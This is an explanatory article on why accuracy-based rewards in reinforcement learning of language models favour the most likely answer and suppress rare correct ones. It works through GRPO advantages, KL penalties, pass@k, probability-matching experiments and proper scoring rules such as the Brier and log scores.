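# How accuracy-based rewards teach models to suppress rare but correct answers

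## What an accuracy reward is, and the ways a correct answer can be rare

An accuracy reward is a training signal that is 1 when a machine-learning model's answer matches a reference answer and 0 when it does not. Researchers also call it a binary or exact-match reward. Its average over many questions is accuracy, the figure most benchmarks report, so the same rule is used to train models and to grade them. Its use in training language models spread quickly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 models in 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained without human-written solutions to imitate. The model was rewarded for getting the final answer right and for setting it out in the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics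 Examination (AIME), a school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A competition problem has one agreed answer, but many questions don't. The same symptoms may mean one illness in most patients and another in a few, a programming task may have two good solutions, one of them unusual, and sometimes the best response is "I don't know". Training on accuracy may suppress these correct but uncommon answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) says that training a model to reason toward a single correct answer "can often suppress alternative plausible hypotheses". An answer can be rare in more than one sense, and a model can lose it in more than one way.

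### From a prompt to a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible output and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different tries. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, and adjusts it so that high-reward outputs become more likely.

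An accuracy reward requires a way to check the model's answer. For mathematics problems, Guo and colleagues required the model to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the reference answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against a set of tests. The accuracy reward R(y, y*) is 1 when the model's output y is equivalent to the reference y*, and 0 otherwise. Training aims to maximise the average of R over the questions in the dataset and the outputs sampled from the model for each question.

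The exact rewards vary between projects. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed attempts to reproduce R1 and found that a wrong answer typically earns either 0 or −1. The training run in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) adds a tenth of a point for correct formatting.

Suppose a question asks for a diagnosis from a patient's notes. A hundred patients have identical notes, but later tests show that sixty have condition A, thirty have B and ten have C. These shares are the question's label distribution, and A, the most probable label, is the modal answer in the labels. Each patient supplies one training example with one reference answer, so a model that answers B earns a reward of 1 on thirty examples and 0 on the other seventy.

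### One training step with eight answers

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm Guo and colleagues later used to train R1. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Suppose the next patient with those notes has condition B, and the model, asked eight times, answers A five times, B twice and C once. The two B answers earn 1 and the other six earn 0, so the group average is 2/8, or 0.25. An answer's advantage is its reward minus that average, which is +0.75 for each B and −0.25 for each A and for the C. GRPO in its original form then divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.433, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. The update changes the model's weights to make the two B outputs more probable and the other six less probable. The strength of the push depends on the advantage,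 and a clipping rule limits how much one update can gain by moving far from the policy that produced the samples. Every token of an output has the same advantage, so the update also reinforces the reasoning that led to each B. If the following patient has condition A and the model produces the same eight answers, the normalized advantages are +0.77 for each A and −1.29 for each B and for the C.

With division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 whether a wrong answer earns 0 or −1. The division also gives a rare correct answer a larger advantage. If only one answer in eight were correct, its advantage would be 2.65 with the division and 0.875 without. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a trade-off: dividing gives extra weight to questions on which the samples are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, while not dividing gives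 less weight to questions with a few correct answers among many wrong ones, which may be valuable to learn from. The training recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, omits the division. The result also depends on the formula for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes of such estimates in general. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by seven instead of eight changes 1.73 to 1.62.

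If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, each answer's reward equals the group average and every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes nothing to the update. The update also cannot reinforce a correct answer that never appears in the group.

### The KL penalty

Many training runs maximise the expected reward minus a penalty, β × KL, for moving the policy away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(policy probability ÷ reference-model probability) over the policy's own answers. If the reference model answers A, B and C with probabilities 60%, 30% and 10%, the KL is log(1/0.6), or 0.51, for a policy that always answers A and 2.30 for one that always answers C. With a correct answer worth 1, the penalty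 for always answering A is about 0.02 at the β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.0005 at the β of 0.001 that Guo and colleagues used. Guo and colleagues also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

The penalty came from a setting in which a second model, trained on human preferences, supplies the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy maximising such a reward alone may exploit the second model's errors. A simple correctness check leaves less to exploit, and projects that use one differ on whether to keep the penalty. *Olmo 3* drops it and reports that this allows less restricted updates without destabilising training. Zhang and colleagues list several other projects that omit it and still perform well, and two, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that keep it and report substantial gains. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO without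 the penalty collapsed when training started from scratch with a sparse reward, though the penalty in those experiments tied the policy to a recent snapshot of itself rather than to a separate reference model. Among recent runs with groups of eight, *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* sets β to 0. *Euston* (2026), which trains a model on true and false mathematical statements with a binary reward, sets it to 0.001, which it describes as low.

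### Counting success over several tries

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives an unbiased way to estimate it. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from m. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. For the group of eight with two correct answers, pass@1 is 25%, pass@2 is 46% and pass@4 is 79%.

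Pass@1 and pass@100 can be very different. Codex, the code-writing model that Chen and colleagues tested on 164 programming problems, solved 28.8% of them with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. On one problem, a single sample had a 0.005 chance of passing the tests. At that rate, a hundred independent samples include at least one working program about 39% of the time, so a rare solution that barely affects pass@1 has a much larger effect on pass@100.

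### Five situations

In the question about conditions A, B and C, the correct label varies although the question stays the same. Puri and colleagues give the clinical example of a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who may have acute appendicitis or a right-sided kidney stone. The patient has a single true diagnosis, but the available information is not enough to identify it. The researchers also created this uncertainty deliberately using HotPotQA, a dataset in which each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant. They deleted one or both of the relevant paragraphs. Each question kept its single reference answer, but the remaining text might no longer determine it.

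Several answers can also be valid at once. To investigate the abdominal pain, a clinician might order a complete blood count and a urinalysis, and both are appropriate for the same patient. Proposing the urinalysis is not a mistake even if the reference lists only the blood count, whereas answering B for a patient who has condition A is. Programming tasks can also have several valid answers, since different algorithms can solve the same problem. Whether they all earn the reward depends on the checker. Unit tests pass any program that behaves correctly on them, while a comparison with one stored solution fails nearly all the alternatives. Chen and colleagues graded programs by running them because matching cannot account for the many programs that do the same thing as the reference.

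Sometimes the correct response is to decline to pick. If two replies to a user are equally good, the correct verdict on the pair is a tie. To train the model that scored helpfulness in R1's later training, Guo and colleagues had an earlier DeepSeek model judge each pair of replies four times. They averaged the scores and kept only the pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, which excluded ties and near-ties from the training data. The other way to decline is to say "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. If both relevant paragraphs are removed from a HotPotQA question, a model with no other source of the answer would be right to abstain. But the reference is still the original answer, so a plain accuracy reward gives the abstention 0.

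A class can be rare across a dataset and still be easy to identify in each case. If 100 of 10,000 chest X-rays show a collapsed lung, and the collapse is plain to see in every one of them, the labels split 99% to 1% across the dataset, but each image has only one plausible label. A model that reads the images properly can get all 10,000 right, which nobody can do for the hundred patients whose notes are identical.

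Finally, the model may seldom sample the only correct answer. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, studied a problem from the 2025 AIME: how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0? The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), and counting the pairs that make either factor zero gives 117. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, reached 117 in 3.92% of 128 samples. At that rate, about 73% of groups of eight samples would contain no correct answer and so teach the model nothing about the problem. After training with the accuracy reward, the model got it right in 10.2% of samples.

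### Rare where, and suppressed how

An answer can be rare in the world, in the labels or in the model's samples. Condition C is rare in the world, since it affects ten in a hundred of the patients with those notes. An answer is rare in the labels when the dataset seldom records it, however common it is in the world. For example, ties may be common among pairs of replies but missing from data filtered for clear winners. The answer 117 is rare only in the model's samples, because every correct answer key contains it. The modal answer can also differ between labels and samples. If a model answers B on seven tries out of ten, B is the modal answer in its samples even though A is the modal answer in the labels.

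"Suppress" can mean two things, with different causes. First, the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected reward, may never give an answer. In the 60/30/10 question, that policy always answers A because A is the most likely to match, so B and C would disappear even if training worked perfectly. Second, training may lose an answer even though dropping it does not increase the expected reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a policy that always repeats one correct answer earns exactly the same score as one that spreads over all the correct answers. If a checker accepts two different programs and the trained model only ever writes one of them, it could have kept writing both without lowering its score. For the AIME problem, the optimal policy always answers 117, so a model that still misses it after training scores below the optimum.

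## Why accuracy makes the most likely answer the best one every time

For the hundred patients with identical notes, split 60/30/10 between conditions A, B and C, a policy can only vary how often it gives each answer. Suppose label i is correct with probability q_i and the policy gives answer i with probability p_i. The policy draws its answer without seeing the label, so the chance that both are i is p_i × q_i. Expected accuracy is the sum of these products:

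expected accuracy = 0.6 p_A + 0.3 p_B + 0.1 p_C

The right-hand side is a weighted average of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with the policy's probabilities as the weights. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, and it equals that number only when all the weight is on that number. Always answering A is therefore the only policy that gives the maximum expected reward of 0.60.

A policy that matches the shares, answering A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, earns an average reward of 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.46. Over the hundred patients it gives the right number of each answer, but it assigns them to patients at random. On average, 36 of its 60 A answers, 9 of its 30 B answers and 1 of its 10 C answers are correct.

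The optimum is extreme because expected accuracy is linear in the policy's probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from B to A raises expected accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, whether the policy already answers A 60% of the time or 99%. The gain never shrinks, so expected accuracy keeps rising until the policy always answers A. Answering A for many patients in a row doesn't make B a better answer for the next one, because that patient's chances are again 60%, 30% and 10%. A mixture of answers can do as well only when the top answers are exactly tied. If A and B were each correct 45% of the time, every mixture of the two would earn 0.45 on average.

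A KL penalty makes this linear objective curved, but only slightly at the usual strengths. The policy that maximises expected reward minus the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference-model probability times exp(q_i/β). If the reference model already answers 60/30/10 and β is 0.04, that policy answers A about 99.97% of the time.

### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the model gives one answer per question, that every error receives the same penalty, that the value of an answer does not depend on what anyone else answers, and that the input carries no further information about the label.

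The last of these matters most for rare answers. Suppose a blood test comes back positive for all ten patients with C and for nobody else. The best policy now answers C for those ten and A for the other ninety, and its accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.70. C is as rare as before, but naming it now improves accuracy because the test identifies it. Similarly, a model that never reports the rare but plainly visible collapsed lungs scores 99% when it could score 100%. Under an accuracy reward, the best policy drops an answer only where that answer is not the most likely one given the whole input.

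*Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making* (2026) includes a short proof of the general rule. A decision maker receives evidence in stages and scores 1 for naming the true state. At every stage, the best action is to name a state with the highest current probability, so the maximum expected score is that highest probability averaged over the evidence that might arrive. Some evidence therefore cannot improve accuracy. For example, a different test might come back positive for 24 of the sixty patients with A, 20 of the thirty with B and none with C. A positive result raises the chance of B from 30% to 45%, which a doctor would surely want to know. But A is still the most likely condition whatever the result, so the best policy is still to answer A for everyone, and it still scores 0.60.

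Giving some correct answers more points than others can make a rare answer the best one, but by itself it doesn't make the best policy vary its answers. If a correct C earned 7 points and the other two earned 1, always answering C would be worth 0.7 per patient and always answering A 0.6. The expected score would still be linear in the probability of giving each answer, so the best policy would answer C every time.

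Allowing more than one answer does produce variety. If the model can name two conditions for the same patient and scores when either is right, it should name A and B, for an expected score of 0.90. If it instead draws two answers independently from one policy, always answering A scores only 0.60, because the second draw adds nothing. The best policy answers A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, which scores 0.70. It still never answers C, because C is right only 10% of the time and shifting probability to it from A or B would lower the expected score.

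### What people and animals do

Psychologists have studied this choice since the 1950s, usually with two coloured lights and a small payment for each correct prediction. Maximising means always predicting the more likely outcome, but many people use probability matching, which means predicting each outcome as often as it occurs.

Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, ran a version with 120 students and a computerised bag of marbles. Forty draws, each returned to the bag, had produced thirty marbles of one colour, say green, and ten red. Half the students watched those draws one at a time and half learned only the totals. All then guessed the colours of twenty more draws, earning 50 cents per correct guess. Some guessed draw by draw, while others stated only how many guesses would go to each colour. If the bag is three-quarters green, maximising,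 or guessing green every time, earns $7.50 on average, while matching, or guessing green fifteen times and red five times, earns $6.25. Of the 102 students in the analysis, 46 matched their own estimate of the proportions exactly and 14 always guessed the more common colour. Most of the others were closer to matching than to maximising.

*Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* (Koehler and James, 2014) explains that matching is often called irrational because it violates stochastic dominance, the principle that a bet with a higher chance of winning a prize is better than an otherwise identical bet with a lower chance. If green comes up 70% of the time and red 30%, anyone who predicts red is choosing a 30% chance of the prize over a 70% chance of the same prize. Someone who matches, predicting green 70% of the time and red 30%, will be right 58% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who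 always predicts green. The criticism applies only if each outcome is independent of the last and the probabilities stay fixed.

People may suspect that the colours follow a hidden pattern. If the pattern were three greens and then a red, a player who worked it out would predict red a quarter of the time and never be wrong. Those predictions would have the same proportions as matching, and some researchers think people match because they are looking for such patterns. The marble experiment suggests that this isn't the full explanation. Students who saw only totals, and gave only totals, had no pattern to find or use, yet they matched about as often as the rest. Eighteen of the 46 exact matchers also ranked maximising as the better strategy once they saw the two described side by side, so their matching looks more like a mistake than a considered choice.

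Later experiments have made matching look less universal. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, paid people for picking the right shape over 240 trials. With two shapes that paid off 70% and 30% of the time, five of twenty participants were maximising by the end. With three shapes at 70%, 15% and 15%, twelve of twenty were. The researchers take this as support for the pattern-hunting account, since patterns among three shapes are harder to look for and people give up sooner. But another finding used to support that account has failed to replicate. An earlier experiment with ten people per group had found that a distracting memory task made people maximise more, supposedly by leaving them less capacity to search for patterns. Schulze, James and colleagues (2019), in *Probability matching does not decrease under cognitive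 load*, repeated it with 162 people and 500 trials at 75/25 and found no such effect. People in every group came to choose the likelier outcome more often, and 57 chose it on at least 95 of the last hundred trials. Why people match is still unsettled, but nobody in this debate disputes that always choosing the likelier outcome gives the highest expected accuracy.

Whether animals settle on the most likely answer can depend on what happens after a mistake. In *Probability-Matching in the Fish*, Behrend and Bitterman (1961) trained African mouthbreeders to strike one of two targets for food, with one target correct on 70% of trials. When fish that chose wrongly were then shown the correct target alone and could still earn the pellet, they chose the 70% target 68% of the time on average. When a wrong choice simply went unrewarded, fish on the same problem came to maximise, choosing the 70% target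 nearly every time. Saldana and colleagues found that baboons also maximised when errors lost them food. The baboons mostly stopped when they could correct the error and still eat, although they then tended to pick one side of the screen rather than match their choices to the odds. People in the same study behaved much the same under both rules.

An accuracy reward is like the version without corrections: there is no second try, so the first choice is all that counts.

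### When matching is the better strategy

Matching can be rational when the value of an answer depends on how many others give it. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of having condition A, a 30% chance of B and a 10% chance of C. A hundred rivals each name one condition, and those who are right split a prize of 1. If all hundred say A, each can expect 0.006, and anyone who switches to C would have a 10% chance of taking the whole prize. If sixty say A, thirty say B and ten say C, each can expect 0.01 (0.6/60, 0.3/30 or 0.1/10). Anyone who then moves to another group makes it more crowded and can expect slightly less.

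Alpern and Broom (2026) prove a result of this kind for a race in *Competitive Search with a Faulty Satnav (GPS)*. Several searchers start at a junction where one road leads to a treasure, and all of them see the same unreliable pointer. Those who arrive first share the treasure. With very many searchers, the only symmetric equilibrium is for each to follow the pointer exactly as often as it is right. With fewer, they should follow it slightly more often than that. For example, five searchers facing four roads should each follow the pointer 53% of the time if it is right half the time, and 78% of the time if it is right three-quarters of the time. Variety over repeated tries helps even without competition. A lone searcher should not always follow the pointer, because it never changes, and someone who keeps following a wrong one will never arrive.

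Foraging animals face something like the shared prize. Harper (1982), in *Competitive Foraging in Mallards*, found that ducks split between two food patches in nearly the proportions that theory predicts for birds free to go where they would eat most. The fit was not perfect because the theory assumes that all birds do equally well, while dominant ducks took more than their share.

The other setting is growth under selection. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* illustrates it with animals that nest either in a valley, where their young survive only if it is sunny, or on a plateau, where they survive only if it rains. With a 75% chance of sun, the valley is the better choice for any one animal. But a population that always nests in the valley dies out the first time it rains. The population that grows fastest puts three-quarters of its nests in the valley and the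 rest on the plateau.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, apply the same model to copies of an AI agent. In each generation one action is rewarded, the same one for every copy, and only the copies that took it are reproduced. If the rewarded action is A, B or C with probability 60%, 30% and 10%, and the population divides itself in shares f_A, f_B and f_C, its long-run growth rate depends on

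0.6 log f_A + 0.3 log f_B + 0.1 log f_C

This sum differs from expected accuracy only in the logarithm, which appears because growth multiplies across generations while accuracy adds across questions. The logarithm of a share falls without limit as the share approaches zero, so a population that drops C altogether eventually dies out. The sum is largest when the shares are 60/30/10. A population split 90/5/5 has higher accuracy, 0.56 against 0.46, but in the long run it shrinks relative to the 60/30/10 population by about 30% per generation.

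The paper also works out when matching stops being best, using an example in which one action is rewarded 80% of the time. Matching depends on copies leaving no offspring when their action goes unrewarded. If copies that take the usually rewarded action still leave a tenth of their normal offspring when it goes unrewarded, the best share for that action rises from 80% to 89%, and if they leave a fifth or more, it rises to 100%. Matching also depends on the same action being rewarded for every copy in a generation. If that happens in only half the generations, and the rewarded action is drawn separately for each copy in the rest, the best share is 88%. If it happens in one generation out of ten, the best share is 97%.

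When each copy's luck is independent, a large population grows in each generation by a factor proportional to 0.8f + 0.2(1 − f), where f is the share taking the usual action. This expression is the expected accuracy, and it is highest when f is 100%. The same holds for training on an accuracy reward, because the reward is averaged over many patients whose labels vary independently, and a wrong answer for one patient doesn't reduce the reward for another.

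The evolutionary account is weaker at explaining why people match in the laboratory. Saldana and colleagues point out that it does not explain why children and other primates are more inclined to maximise, or why adults maximise more with three options than with two.

### What a single best answer leaves out

When someone asks one question and wants one answer, and all mistakes are equally bad, the most common answer in the labels is the best choice because it is the most likely to be right. A policy that sometimes gave the answer C to a patient with these notes would be wrong more often, so matching the label frequencies is not a general remedy. A patient who happened to be given C would get a worse guess and learn nothing about the odds.

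A model that has learned to answer A every time gives the same answer whether the shares are 60/30/10, 98/1/1 or 34/33/33, so an observer can't work out the shares however often they ask. DiBerardino and Anderson (2025), in *Explaining Human Choices with Simple Vector Representations*, point out that if people in an experiment always chose the most likely option, the experimenter could tell that they had learned which option that was, but not what they knew about the others. Matching, which means choosing each option about as often as it is correct, scores lower but reveals the whole distribution to anyone who watches for long enough.

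The missing shares matter whenever the user does more than accept the answer. If C is deadly and easy to treat, a 10% chance of it may justify a test, while a 0.1% chance may not. If a test rules out A, B becomes the most likely condition at 75%, but a doctor who has only the answer "A" wouldn't know what to look for next. A hospital that ordered drugs based on the model's answers for a hundred patients would buy enough for a hundred cases of A and none for the forty patients who have B or C.

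A model can include less likely answers in its response and still give the most likely one as its final answer. For example, it could give A as its best guess and list B and C with chances of 30% and 10%. But if the checker grades only the final answer, this response gets the same reward as "A" alone, so the accuracy reward gives the model no reason to include B and C or to get their chances right.

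## What proper scoring rules reward that accuracy does not

A checker could grade a list of probabilities instead of a single answer. For the patient who has condition A, B or C with probabilities 60%, 30% and 10%, the model would state a probability for each condition. A scoring rule is a function that computes a score from the stated probabilities and the outcome, which here is the condition the patient turned out to have.

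Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described how existing scores gave weather forecasters a reason to "hedge", or forecast something other than what they expected in order to score better. He proposed a score for probability forecasts that removes this incentive.

### Proper and strictly proper

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the property Brier wanted. If a forecaster believes the outcome follows the distribution q but reports r, S(r, q) is the score the forecaster should expect. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(r, q) for every q and r, so that no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every report other than q has a lower expected score. Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952 and the word "proper"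 to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

A scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper can be of little use. In the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, Border points out that a rule that gives the same score whatever happens is proper. A forecaster scores the same under such a rule whether they lie or tell the truth.

Accuracy is also proper, but not strictly proper. As a scoring rule, it gives 1 point if the outcome the report rates most probable occurs and 0 if it does not, and outcomes tied for the top share the point equally. For our patient, any report that puts A alone at the top has an expected score of 0.60, whether it is 60/30/10, 100/0/0 or 34/33/33. A report that puts B alone at the top has an expected score of 0.30. The honest report therefore gets the highest possible expected score, but so does every other report that puts A alone at the top.

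### Three scores that are strictly proper

The Brier loss adds up the squared errors in the stated probabilities. If the patient has condition B, the error on B is 1 minus its stated probability, and the error on each other condition is the probability stated for it. The total runs from 0 for a correct and certain forecast to 2 for a wrong and certain one. The honest report of 60/30/10 has a loss of 0.26 if the patient has A, 0.86 for B and 1.26 for C, which averages

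0.6 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 1.26 = 0.54

The report 100/0/0 loses nothing on the patients with A and 2 on the other 40%, an average of 0.80.

The logarithmic loss, which Good proposed, is −log r_i, where r_i is the probability stated for the outcome that occurred. With natural logarithms, the honest report has an expected loss of about 0.90 nats. The report 100/0/0 has an infinite expected loss because it gives zero probability to conditions that 40% of the patients have.

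The spherical score is r_i divided by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, and higher is better. It comes from psychology, according to the review by Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. The expected score is 0.678 for the honest report and 0.600 for the confident one.

| Report (A/B/C) | Accuracy | Brier loss | Log loss | Spherical score |
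|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.678 |
| 60/10/30 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.619 |
| 34/33/33 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.09 | 0.582 |
| 98/1/1 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.85 | 0.604 |
| 100/0/0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | infinite | 0.600 |

All three scores rank the honest report best, but they rank the others differently. The Brier loss is lower for 60/10/30 than for 34/33/33, while the log loss is higher. The spherical score ranks 34/33/33 last, below total confidence in A. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule should depend on what the forecasts are for.

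### Why the honest report is the best one

Once the model has stated its probabilities, its score depends only on whether the patient has A, B or C. Its expected score is the average of the three possible scores, weighted by the true probabilities, so for a fixed report it is linear in those probabilities. On a graph with the true distribution along the base and expected score as height, each report's expected score forms a plane.

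The highest plane above each point of the base gives one point of a surface G. This surface is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl or is flat in places. Under a proper rule, the plane for the report q touches G above q and lies on or below it everywhere else, so it is a tangent plane. If G is curved everywhere, each plane touches it at only one point, and the rule is strictly proper.

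The construction also works in reverse. Any convex surface G gives a proper rule if the score for a report r comes from the tangent plane at r:

S(r, i) = G(r) + G′_i(r) − Σ_j r_j G′_j(r)

Here i is the outcome that occurred and G′_j is the slope of G in the direction of outcome j. Statisticians call this the Savage representation, after Leonard Savage's 1971 paper. John McCarthy stated a version without proof in 1956, and Hendrickson and Buehler generalised it in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971).

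For the Brier score, G(r) is the sum of the squared probabilities minus 1, and its slope in direction j is 2r_j. The formula then gives

S(r, i) = Σ r_j² − 1 + 2r_i − 2Σ r_j² = 2r_i − Σ r_j² − 1

This is the Brier loss with its sign reversed. Averaging over the true probabilities q gives 2Σ q_j r_j − Σ r_j² − 1, which can be rearranged as

S(r, q) = (Σ q_j² − 1) − Σ (r_j − q_j)²

The first bracket does not depend on the report. The last sum is the squared distance between the report and the truth, which is zero only when the two match, so the honest report is the unique optimum. In the running example, the first bracket is 0.46 − 1 = −0.54. The report 100/0/0 is off by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, whose squares add up to 0.26, and 0.54 + 0.26 gives the 0.80 in the table.

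Other choices of the surface G give the other scoring rules. For the log score, G is Σ r_j log r_j, and a dishonest report lowers the expected score by Σ q_j log(q_j/r_j). This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, like the KL penalty, but it averages over the true labels rather than the policy's own answers. For the spherical score, G is the length of r as a vector, and the expected score is the length of q times the cosine of the angle between r and q. For accuracy, G is the largest of the three probabilities. This surface has three flat faces, and all reports that give A the highest probability lie on the same face, so they have the same expected score.

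### What a mistake about a 1% answer costs

Suppose the true shares are 69% A, 30% B and 1% C. The table shows how much each of four mistakes worsens the expected score compared with reporting the true shares. All four leave A at the top, so none affects accuracy.

| Report (A/B/C) | Mistake | Extra Brier loss | Extra log loss | Lost spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30/0 | C left out | 0.00020 | infinite | 0.00008 |
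| 69.9/30/0.1 | C ten times too low | 0.00016 | 0.014 | 0.00006 |
| 60/30/10 | C ten times too high | 0.016 | 0.073 | 0.0079 |
| 68.1/30.9/1 | A slightly low, B slightly high | 0.00016 | 0.00019 | 0.00009 |

The Brier loss depends on differences between probabilities, so cutting C from 1% to 0.1% raises the expected loss by the same amount as moving 0.9 percentage points from A to B. The log loss depends on ratios, so the mistake about C raises it over seventy times as much as the one about A and B. Leaving C out also gives a higher expected log loss than stating it at 10%, but a lower expected Brier loss.

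The Brier loss is strictly proper, so dropping a 1% answer always raises the expected loss, but by so little that random variation can easily obscure it. The average difference in loss between 70/30/0 and the honest report would reach twice its standard error only after about 9,500 patients. Under the log loss, the first patient with C gives the report 70/30/0 an infinite loss.

A 1989 result by Mark Schervish, restated by Gneiting and Raftery, explains the difference in terms of decisions. For the yes-or-no question of whether the patient has C, suppose a doctor orders a test when the stated chance is above a threshold t. A missed case carries a penalty of 1 − t, and a needless test carries a penalty of t. Under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no question amounts to a weighted sum of these penalties over different thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally.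 The log score's weights are proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 1% has about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%. Accuracy puts all its weight at 50%. A doctor who would test for C at a 5% chance needs to know whether the chance is 1% or 10%, but accuracy does not distinguish them because both are below 50%.

The log score's severity can be a drawback. Waghmare and Ziegel note that it harshly penalizes a forecast that gave too little probability to what happened, however good the forecast was otherwise. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models with a reward that combines correctness with a score for stated confidence. They use the Brier score because the log score is unbounded and can give a wrong answer a higher total reward than a right one. The choice may matter less in other settings. Deka (2026), in *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions*,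 trained biomedical text classifiers with several objectives, some of which added the spherical score to the log score. After a standard rescaling of the probabilities, no objective produced clearly better calibration than the log score alone.

### A stated distribution and a sampled answer

Proper scoring rules evaluate a reported probability distribution. In reinforcement learning with an accuracy reward, the checker receives only one answer sampled from the policy. If the patient has condition B, the policy's expected reward is the probability that it answers B. If we treat the policy's probabilities as a reported distribution r, this expected reward is the linear score, which equals r_i when outcome i occurs.

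The linear score is improper. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, show that for a yes-or-no event, a forecaster always does best under this score by reporting 0 if they believe the chance is below one half and 1 if they believe it is above. In the running example, the honest distribution scores 0.46, the same as a policy that matches the label shares, and total confidence in A scores 0.60, the same as a policy that always answers A. An accuracy reward for sampled answers therefore penalises a policy for sampling in proportion to its honest probabilities, whereas an accuracy rule that grades only the top entry of a stated list does not penalise stating them.

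Replacing accuracy with the Brier loss would not help if the model still gave only an answer. The scorer would have to treat "A" as the report 100/0/0, with a loss of 0 if A is right and 2 if it is wrong. The average loss is then twice the error rate, which is 0.80 for a policy that always answers A and 1.08 for one that answers in the proportions 60/30/10. The honest report of 60/30/10 has an average loss of 0.54, but to give it, the model has to state all three probabilities in a single output. The best policy would give this report every time, so its samples would not vary, but each one would include B and C.

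A model can be scored on its distribution without writing it out in words. When developers train a model to imitate reference answers, the training software applies the log loss to the probability the model assigns to each one. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that a strictly proper score, averaged over pairs of questions and answers, is best when the model has the true distribution of answers for each question. A model trained this way on the hundred patients would therefore have its optimum at 60/30/10, where it would sample its answers in those proportions. Switching to an accuracy reward would move the optimum to 100/0/0, even though the patients and their labels had not changed.

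### Calibrated reports that say little

Under a strictly proper score, a model's best strategy is to report its beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong or vague. If its internal estimate is 90/5/5 and the true shares are 60/30/10, reporting 90/5/5 still gives the best expected score according to that estimate. Only feedback from real labels can correct the estimate.

Calibrated probabilities may still contain little information. Calibration means that stated chances match observed frequencies, so conditions given a 30% chance occur 30% of the time. Gneiting and Raftery distinguish it from sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. A forecaster who always reports the long-run frequencies is calibrated but often not sharp.

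Brier's example consists of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have given a loss of 0.42, compared with 0.60 for forecasting dry weather with certainty every time. A forecaster with no skill therefore does best by stating the usual frequencies instead of naming the most common outcome. The actual forecasts varied from one occasion to the next and had a loss of 0.19.

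Likewise, reporting 60/30/10 for all hundred patients is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between them. A model that also has the results of a blood test identifying the ten patients with C can report C with certainty for those ten, and A at 67% and B at 33% for the other ninety. These reports are also calibrated, and they reduce the average Brier loss from 0.54 to 0.40.

Waghmare and Ziegel describe a way to separate these effects:

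expected loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the loss from reporting the overall shares for everyone, here 0.54. Discrimination is the reduction in loss available from telling cases apart, which is 0.14 with the blood test. Miscalibration is the loss added by giving the groups the wrong probabilities. If the model used the test but reported only a 50% chance of C for the ten positive patients, with A and B at 33% and 17%, its miscalibration would be 0.04 and its total loss 0.44. It would be worse calibrated than a model that reported 60/30/10 for everyone, but it would score better and be more useful to a doctor.

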